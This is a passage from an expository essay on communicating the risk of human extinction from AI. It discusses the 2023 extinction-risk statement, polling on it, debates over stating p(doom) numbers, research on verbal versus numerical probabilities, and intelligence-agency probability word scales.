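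Equal importance is easier to defend, since a worse outcome can make up for a lower probability. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk from Covid of roughly 0.3%. A 0.3% chance of extinction poses the same risk of death to each person. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.3% could therefore consider it as important as Covid, provided that action against it would be equally effective.

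The word "other" supports the third meaning, because "other societal-scale risks" implies that extinction from AI is also a societal-scale risk. A government can list floods and terrorism in a register of national risks without ranking them. A reader who takes the sentence this way learns almost nothing about *p*.

Poll results also count against reading the statement as a claim that the risks are equally likely. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a think tank press release, describes an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults in which 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, 8% a pandemic and only 4% AI. In June, 59% of the public agreed with the statement. Most of those who agreed probably didn't think AI was as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, though the April poll asked only for the most likely cause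 and so would have missed anyone who considered AI a close second.

Some critics thought the comparison set a standard that AI didn't meet. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They pointed out that the pandemic was still going on and that Russian aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that AI could pose extreme risks but put more urgent AI harms first, because researchers have limited resources.

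The simple inequality leaves out urgency. It makes sense to deal with the emergency first if an effort against the distant danger would work just as well if it began in five years. But if starting then would be too late, even a distant danger can be urgent. The case for waiting in the Brookings commentary rested partly on evidence that AI progress had slowed, which later advances have made outdated.

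### How Americans responded in 2023

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities showed it to US adults recruited online. Rethink Priorities adjusted the answers of 2,407 people to match the population and estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral.

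The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, raised by some very high answers. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero.

People who put the probability at zero have a good reason to reject the statement, but twice as many people disagreed with it as chose zero, so at least half of those who disagreed must have thought there was some risk. About half of adults gave a probability of 15% or less, while 59% agreed with the statement, so at least 9% must have agreed while giving a probability of 15% or less.

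In the April survey, which used words instead of percentages, 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Its questions covered the next 10 and 50 years, which may explain part of the difference. Still, many people who choose "not at all likely" from a list would apparently give a number well above zero if asked for one.

People could agree with the statement without being afraid. In June, 68% of adults said they worried "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies.

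### Why some people disagreed

In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new participants whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement and why. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some comments fitting more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What it disputes |
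|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | How AI compares with other uses of effort |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Probability |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Urgency |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Probability |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly the cost of acting |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | Probability |

The most common objection was therefore about how AI risk ranks against other priorities, and someone could raise it while estimating the risk of extinction at 1% or even 10%. Many comments rejected the comparison in the statement, including one that read "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among younger participants who disagreed, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones.

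Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but notes that these comments don't prove it. Someone can deny that AI is as serious as nuclear war and still be very concerned about AI. The sample was also small and not weighted to match the population, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones.

A later survey provides better evidence that a comparison can reduce agreement. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities showed some US adults a statement of concern about ethical problems with AI, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and showed others a version that put these problems above more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain version and 1.0 for the comparison. The 2023 wording may have had a smaller effect, because "alongside" is a weaker claim than "above".

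### Polls with other wording

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 sentence word for word, but several have tested related claims. For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June. Participants read that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed, with little difference between the parties.

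That is far more agreement than the 2023 statement received, but the item is about loss of control instead of extinction, mentions no competing priorities, and calls only for Congress to address the risk. It also combines two claims, so someone who doubts that the risk is serious but sees no harm in Congress looking into it might well choose "agree".

The wording of the likelihood matters too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) was ten points lower. Both questions are about what AI could do, but in Jain's poll that summer, only 27% of voters said that extinction from AI was likely.

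Jain also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. This is a stricter test of priority than asking whether people agree with a statement, because a person can agree that any number of things should be priorities.

### The case for leaving out the number

A priority claim can unite people whose estimates differ, as well as people who agree on the probability but not on what to do. A long list of names also creates the common knowledge the organisers wanted, without starting an argument over a percentage.

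Expert concern seems to influence the public. In a comment on Elsey and Moss (2024), *Pulse 2024*, Moss recalls that people who agreed with the 2023 statement gave reasons such as having seen *The Terminator* and "tech experts" being worried. Rethink Priorities didn't count these reasons, so nobody knows how common each was.

Organisers can also choose signatories to answer a particular doubt. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". Its opening lines give no probability, but they state that none of the signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) presents the letter partly as a response to people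 who dismiss such warnings as industry hype. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but couldn't sign because he had worked with AI companies. The 2023 statement was more open to the suspicion of hype because the heads of three AI companies had signed it.

### The case against

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini objected that the 2023 statement spread alarm without describing a mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. This makes the claim hard to assess, because a reader who doesn't know how the disaster would happen can't judge what would prevent it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might help if the danger is a terrorist using AI to design a virus, but it would do much less if the danger is an AI system escaping human control. But naming one mechanism would have put off signatories who feared another.

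"Priority" is just as vague about what should be done. One signatory might want a larger research budget and another a worldwide ban, and signing the statement commits neither of them to a specific policy.

A statement of this kind may also fail to move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues consider the 2023 statement the most successful effort so far to draw attention to extinction risk, but they found little sign that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. They wrote in November 2025, before the subject became what Gowers calls "a hot topic". Their test compared themes, so it doesn't show whether a percentage would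 have worked better than a priority claim.

Events also cannot prove a priority claim wrong. If people are still thriving in 2100, the signatories can say that their efforts worked or that humanity was lucky. A single estimate of 10% has almost the same weakness, since survival is consistent with that too. But if a forecaster gives many dated probabilities, others can score the record, which they cannot do with "should be a global priority". Critics of a priority claim have to argue instead that the effort would fail or would do more good elsewhere.

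A priority claim is more informative when it includes a spending figure. By Jones's rough calculation, eliminating a 1% risk is worth 5% of GDP a year for two decades, so spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.2 percentage points of risk. Anyone who called for that much spending on these grounds would have to put the risk at 0.2% or more, which is above the sceptics' 0.1%. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, could join the call only by believing that the spending would remove more than half of the risk. A statement calling for this spending would probably attract fewer signatures than the 2023 statement.

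## Deciding whether to state a number

A priority claim lets someone avoid saying how likely extinction is. Anyone who does want to say how likely it is has to decide whether to give a number. That depends on whether they have a number worth reporting and whether their audience will understand it as they mean it. A number can meet one of these conditions without the other. A forecaster might spend months arriving at 3% and then find that readers treat it as a measurement, while an executive might make up 20% on a podcast and have every listener understand that it's a guess.

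### The case against p(doom) figures

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that nobody has a number worth reporting to a government. They don't object to researchers or companies forecasting extinction, but they argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that an unexplained probability has no authority.

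Forecasters often justify a probability by counting similar past cases, which they call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers in the same city. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

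A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ruined the world's harvests, but scientists can extrapolate to large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

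That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from almost zero to 1% among superforecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take roughly a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on which of the two usual scoring methods is used, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

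They suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, responds to Hubinger's figure with a shorter version of the argument. Gold argues that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on during the Covid pandemic, and that nobody has anything like that for extinction from AI.

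Harford is more concerned about what the numbers are for than where they come from. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to improve decisions. Even an accurate prediction may not help with a decision. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. It mattered far more to the company whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, but the planners didn't seriously consider this.

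### Replies to the case against

People use probabilities elsewhere without a reference class. Nobody can measure how often a particular company goes bankrupt, yet investors estimate the chance that it will, and their estimates affect its share price. The comparison is imperfect, because investors lose money when they guess badly and can learn from thousands of other companies, while somebody who overstates the risk of extinction loses at most some of their reputation. The example still shows that a subjective probability can be useful.

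Numbers also let readers follow a changing judgement. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that would have suited any of the three figures. One successful forecast proves little, but anyone following the numbers could see the danger growing.

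Stating numbers can also expose a contradiction. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. The probability that the attack happens and extinction follows is then 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. At least one of the three figures has to change. If the sceptic had called extinction "negligible", the attack "very unlikely" and its effect "more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake.

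Forecasters are hard to score, especially when their estimates are small. It is nearly impossible to tell from a record whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million, but much easier to check a habit of saying 10%. If a forecaster correctly gave 10% to each of 50 independent events, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

Extinction can't supply those 50 events, but smaller disasters might. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's new project also estimate the chances of much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. Harford notes that people can observe these losses and may learn something from them about larger risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. A good record on elections wouldn't make them believe someone's forecast of an alien landing. Still, they favour forecasts of AI's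 progress and economic effects, which would at least show who understands the technology.

Scored forecasts also leave less room for excuses. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), forecasters who are wrong can usually say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. When people with opposing views put probabilities on the same questions, the side that keeps losing comes under growing pressure to reconsider.

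The argument about legitimacy applies to inaction as well. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that someone who distrusts all the estimates can't be confident that restricting AI is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, while the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

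A writer can answer Harford's objection by giving a probability and also describing how the disaster might happen. The mainframe planners needed both a forecast and a better question. But a writer with room for only one sentence may have to choose, and an account of how people could lose control of AI might well be more useful to a legislator than a percentage.

### What forecasters lose by using words

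Replacing a percentage with a phrase would lose nothing if personal judgements contained only coarse information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

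Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so a lower score is better. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Friedman and colleagues then replaced each number with the midpoint of the range a phrase would cover, and scored the forecasts again.

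| Size of the categories | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms used by US intelligence since 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal ranges, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal ranges, like "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters look large partly because their error was already so small. Their median losses were lower, at 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. Using the seven official terms reduces accuracy very little for most people. Crude categories reduce it a good deal more, especially for the best forecasters.

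Practice and an hour of training in probability predicted who could make fine distinctions, while education and numeracy hardly did. This is encouraging for people who think they are too bad at maths to give a number, but nobody can practise forecasting extinction and check their accuracy.

The results carry over only partly to AI. On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days, rather than decades, before the question closed. The evidence was also mixed for the lowest probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the error for the whole group rose by 3.4% on average but fell slightly at the median. Superforecasters still lost accuracy from this rounding, but even they could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability on average, which would make each level about nine percentage points wide. Levels that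 wide are far too coarse to show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 1% risk.

Words would still hide most of the disagreement about AI. With seven equal ranges, the sceptics' 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and a worried researcher's 10% would all fall in the lowest range and be read as its midpoint, about 7%. A reader who saw only the category couldn't tell that the three disagree.

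### Does "serious risk" have a better basis?

Gold writes that "of course AI poses serious risks" and that people should warn about them without making up numbers. Gold includes the risks of today's relatively weak systems, and there is plenty of evidence for some of those. A warning of "a serious risk of human extinction" is a harder case, because it rests on the same evidence as a percentage would.

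If "serious" describes only how bad extinction would be, a speaker can call the risk serious without evidence about its likelihood. But the word would then apply equally to the risk of an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a danger that governments don't worry much about. If "serious" also describes the chance, the speaker needs some reason to think the chance isn't tiny. A speaker who can't tell whether the chance is 10% or one in a million can't know whether the risk is serious in this sense.

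The phrase does need less support than an exact figure, because the speaker has to exclude only the very low probabilities. The same is true of "above 1%". The objection that a number has no basis is therefore a reason to make a weaker claim, whether in words or numbers, or to give no estimate if the speaker really has nothing to go on.

Critics of p(doom) also make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a probability judgement without a number. They also report that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. This comparison is clearer than "much too high" would have been.

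### Belief and plausibility

Lohn agrees that a single probability poorly describes a risk about which people know very little, so he proposes asking for more numbers. He takes two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, and illustrates them with his example of a six-sided die with three sides that nobody has seen.

- *Belief* measures the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%.
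- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides in six are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
- The gap between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. It corresponds to the three unseen sides.

An expert on AI could describe a view in the same way with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates

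*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

For the die this gives (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6), or one in three. Very different views about AI can produce the same probability.

| Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe has a one-in-four chance of happening, as someone might know that a spinner is one-quarter red. The expert in the second row knows almost nothing and arrives at 25% because the little evidence this person has counts three to one against catastrophe. A legislator might reasonably act on the first expert's figure but respond to the second's by funding more research.

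The triplets can also show what people disagree about. Lohn gives a possible triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics, who put extinction at 0.1%, and one of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group, who put it at 25%. The two groups would then find the evidence *for* catastrophe equally weak, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, because nobody asked them.

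He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer the two added questions in words, so the advice is useful even to people who never calculate a triplet.

The method leaves a lot to judgement. An expert still has to produce the numbers, and Lohn accepts that they are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The conversion to a probability also depends on how the analyst divides the ignorance. Lohn's formula in effect divides it in the same proportions as the known evidence. If an analyst instead divided it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second expert's probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, while the first expert's would stay at 25%.

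Combining experts' beliefs causes further trouble. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If the remainder represents certainty of safety, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. How the analyst treats the remainder and which rule they use can therefore change the answer about tenfold. Lohn acknowledges that such results are an important shortcoming.

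Nobody appears to have tested how the public would understand these measures. "Plausible" and "belief" are familiar words, which Lohn counts as an advantage, but their everyday meanings differ from their technical ones. The headline "Extinction from AI is 99.7% plausible" would alarm people, even though the second expert meant mainly that there is little evidence against it. For a public statement, it would be safer to say "I would put it at 25%, but I have very little evidence either way".

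### What speakers and readers prefer

Even a speaker with a good numerical estimate may not want to state it. Researchers have often found that people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. They call this the communication mode preference paradox.

Juanchich and Sirota (2020), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, reviewed the evidence about speakers and found it less clear than the usual summary suggests. Family doctors gave patients a numerical estimate of their cardiovascular risk in only 11% of 70 consultations. In another study, four basketball experts predicted the events of a game; three almost always used words and the fourth almost always used numbers. Ordinary people in that study used words for about two-thirds of their predictions.

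Many of the experiments compared a vague phrase with an exact percentage, so participants who chose the phrase may have wanted to avoid precision rather than numbers. When other researchers offered a choice between a phrase such as "possible" and a range such as 30–40%, most people chose the range.

Juanchich and Sirota then ran three experiments of their own. People tended to use words when their uncertainty came from not knowing something, and numbers when it came from known frequencies, as with a lottery. The difference was much smaller when the information was equally precise in both cases.

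Uncertainty about extinction from AI comes almost entirely from a lack of knowledge, so it is not surprising that many researchers would rather say "a meaningful risk" than "12%". They are not necessarily hiding anything. But the results also suggest that someone who finds "12%" too exact might be comfortable with "somewhere between 5% and 25%", which would give readers much more information than "a meaningful risk".

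Readers' preference for numbers weakens when they know that the probability is uncertain, and preferring a format doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. Two people can also react very differently to the same number. Lina Khan, for example, described 15% as optimistic.

### Credibility and blame

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that an invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. General David Gray, who wrote their report to President Kennedy, described the plan as having "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Gray thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. Kennedy resented his advisers' lack of clarity, and 16 years later Gray still regretted not insisting on figures.

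The vague phrase protected nobody in that case, though people often expect it to. The basketball study offers little support for the idea that experts use words rather than numbers to avoid blame. Juanchich and Sirota point out that the experts didn't use words more often when their listeners had money at stake and so had more reason to blame them for a mistake.

In experiments on financial advice, the effect of using words or numbers on an adviser's credibility depended on the outcome. The 859 Canadian and American participants imagined acting on an adviser's forecast about a share. If the adviser had called a large rise "unlikely" and the price then rose, participants judged the adviser less credible than one who had given a chance of 20% or 25%. If the price fell, they judged the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible. For high probabilities, it made no difference whether the adviser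 used words or numbers.

The direction a phrase suggests explains this better than a general preference for numbers. Calling a price rise "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser looks foolish if the price rises and wise if it falls. A "20% chance" is less clear as advice, so the result affects the adviser's reputation less.

The reputational risk in forecasting extinction is lopsided, because nobody would be left to judge a forecaster who had called it unlikely. If people are alive in 2036, those who said in 2026 that extinction within ten years was "unlikely" will look right, and those who said "10%" may look like alarmists, although a 10% forecast gives survival a 90% chance. A speaker who cares mainly about reputation therefore has a reason to avoid the number, even if it is the more honest statement.

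### Numbers as a sign of expertise

Gold worries that journalists and other non-technical people will hear "10%" from someone whose job title includes "alignment science" and assume it is an expert estimate. Gold notes that Hubinger left university in 2019 and that no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the figure relies on the speaker's reputation rather than any data.

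People often treat precise numbers as a sign of expertise, unless they think the precision is unwarranted. But in some experiments, forecasters who used numbers seemed no more credible than those who used words until participants learned the outcome. A speaker's reputation also makes a statement more credible, even without a number. Without the percentage, readers would still have seen a senior safety researcher at Anthropic say that AI could kill all humans, and many would have taken that as an expert's opinion too.

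A speaker can make a number less likely to sound like a measurement by saying where it comes from, for example "My guess is 10%, and other people in my field say 1% or 50%" instead of "there is a 10% chance". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind their figures, so policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough.

Reports of a number can still omit or change other details. Shendruk describes Hubinger's figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, although he said "within the next decade", which in September 2026 meant by 2036. She also lists Sam Altman's p(doom) as ">0%", which may look more scientific than "non-zero" but contains no more information.

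### Do people decide differently?

Whether a speaker states a probability in words or as a number could affect decisions even among people who understand the words as the speaker intended. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested this on 200 people in Britain. In each of five rounds, participants drew a lottery ticket that paid £2 if it won. For 149 of them, the chance of winning was described with one of the IPCC's phrases, and the other 51 saw it as a percentage.

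Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The computer made a random offer between nothing and £2. If the offer was above their price, they sold the ticket for the amount offered, and otherwise they kept it. This gave them a reason to name their true lowest price, because a higher one might make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and a lower one might force them to sell for less than they wanted. Afterwards Bodenberger and Thommes paid out on one round chosen at random.

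| Phrase and percentage | Average winnings | Average price, words | Average price, number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally unlikely", 1% | 2p | 76p | 75p |
| "Unlikely", 25% | 50p | 89p | 98p |
| "About as likely as not", 50% | 100p | 109p | 120p |
| "Likely", 75% | 150p | 140p | 154p |
| "Virtually certain", 99% | 198p | 163p | 173p |

At 50% and above, people who read words asked for 10 to 14 pence less, though these raw differences were significant only at the 10% level. Part of the gap for "likely" probably arose because participants took the word to mean 69% on average, not 75%. On a £2 ticket, that difference alone is worth about 11 pence.

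Bodenberger and Thommes therefore repeated the analysis using only participants whose translations were close to the intended number, and also matched the two groups by age and gender. The gap was about 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence for "likely", both significant at the 5% level, but it was not significant for the other three phrases. Even people who had correctly guessed that "likely" meant about 75% seemed to value the ticket less because they couldn't be sure. Psychologists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

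The sample was fairly small, especially the group that saw numbers, and the matched comparison for "likely" included only 61 of the 149 people who saw words. Bodenberger and Thommes advise managers to use numbers, which is reasonable for a project with a 50% or 75% chance of success. The case for using numbers in a warning about AI is much weaker, because most published extinction estimates mentioned so far are between 0.1% and 25%, and the experiment found no significant effect at either 1% or 25%.

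The tickets also offered a gain, while extinction is a loss. If people dislike vagueness about losses too, a vague warning should make them more eager to avoid the danger. But Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier work suggesting that ambiguity aversion may apply only to gains with moderate or high probabilities. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether "a small chance of extinction" would lead to more or less action than "a 5% chance". The stakes were also tiny, and participants decided only for themselves.

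The result at 1% may be the most relevant one for AI. People in both groups priced a ticket worth 2 pence on average at about 75 pence, so they greatly overvalued a very small chance however they read about it. Those with better numeracy scores generally overvalued it less. If people treat small chances of disaster in the same way, replacing "exceptionally unlikely" with "1%" won't be enough to make them respond in proportion to the risk.

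### Choosing a format

A range is often a good compromise for a speaker with a rough estimate, but it needs care when the figures are very small. If someone puts the risk of extinction at "between 0.1% and 10%" and considers every value in the range equally likely, the average is about 5%. If they instead consider 0.1% to 1% as likely as 1% to 10%, with the probability spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, the average is only about 2%. The speaker can prevent this confusion by adding which part of the range seems most likely.

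Words alone are a poor choice for speakers who have a clear estimate and withhold it only because they fear the reaction. They could use a mixed format, which gives the phrase and the number together.

Explicitly refusing to give a number is more informative than silence if the speaker explains the refusal. Wolfe said he didn't know his probabilities on literal extinction, so readers learned that someone inside OpenAI had no estimate to offer. They would have learned more if he had said what he could rule out or what evidence would change his mind. A company that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to keep building more powerful AI, and if it does keep building, it is acting as if the risk were acceptable.

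| Format | When it suits the speaker | When it suits readers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | The estimate stays roughly the same when the speaker approaches the question in different ways, and the speaker can give reasons for it | They have to compare risks or policies, and will see the event, the deadline and the source of the figure | "My own judgement is that there is about a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100." |
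| A range | The speaker can rule out very low and very high values but can't choose between those in the middle | They need to know how firm the estimate is | "I would put it between 2% and 15%, most likely near the lower end." |
| Words alone | Several signatories agree on the warning but not on a figure | The statement asks only for attention, and nobody has to weigh this risk against another | "Extinction from AI is unlikely, but not so unlikely that governments can ignore it." |
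| A refusal to estimate | The speaker's figure changes by a factor of ten or more with small changes in the question | They would probably mistake a guess for a measurement | "I can't give a probability. I can't rule extinction out, and I know of little evidence either way." |

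## Fixed word scales in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have tried to standardize what probability words mean by using a *fixed word scale*, an official list that assigns each phrase a numeric range. Under the American scale, an analyst who writes "unlikely" should mean a chance of 20–45%. A similar list could settle what "unlikely" means in a warning about AI, but only if readers understood the word as the list defines it.

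### Sherman Kent's scale

Sherman Kent began work on a word scale after a misunderstanding in 1951 over the phrase "serious possibility". The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which he had helped to found, had used the phrase in an assessment of the Soviet threat to Yugoslavia. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for, and was jolted by his answer of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack.

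The members of the board that approved the wording had meant anything from 20% to 80% by it, which disturbed both Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board. The members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed, and they had already issued 28 estimates in the same way. People drafting a joint letter about AI could also agree on "serious risk" without noticing that they disagree about how large the risk is.

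Kent and Foster set out to fix the meanings. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They started again with five numerical ranges and chose a phrase for each.

| Kent's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 points |
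| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 points |

Sherman Kent's scale of probability words left out "possible". Analysts were to use it only for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". Kent hoped that the word alone would prompt readers to make contingency plans. An AI researcher who has no estimate of extinction risk could use "possible" in the same way, but the public doesn't know Kent's rule, and some readers would take the word to mean about 50%.

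Kent also noticed that calling an important event "improbable" when it has a 30% chance sounds more negative than the writer intends. Teigen later studied this problem as directionality. Kent's only solution was to use a few more words.

Some of Kent's colleagues opposed any fixed scale. Kent called them "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" a little unkindly. The poets believed that a writer could convey only a general impression about such uncertain matters, and one of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". They wanted to keep writing "may well" and "distinctly possible", which suggest odds without committing the writer to them. Kent considered this fudging, and thought that writers used "serious possibility" to avoid responsibility for a difficult judgement.

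But Kent conceded the poets' best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He also had trouble with his superiors, because nobody would tell the director of central intelligence that a new phrase he wrote down at the final meeting wasn't allowed. Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

According to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 it began putting percentages into some of its reports, because senior Pentagon officials had complained about vague language. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 (17%) replied, and a majority of them favoured the percentages, though readers who liked the numbers may have been more likely to reply. In July 1976 the agency began attaching percentages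 to every major judgement in one of its regular series, a practice that lasted at least until August 1977.

### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out the US scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

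| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | About 55–75% |
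| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
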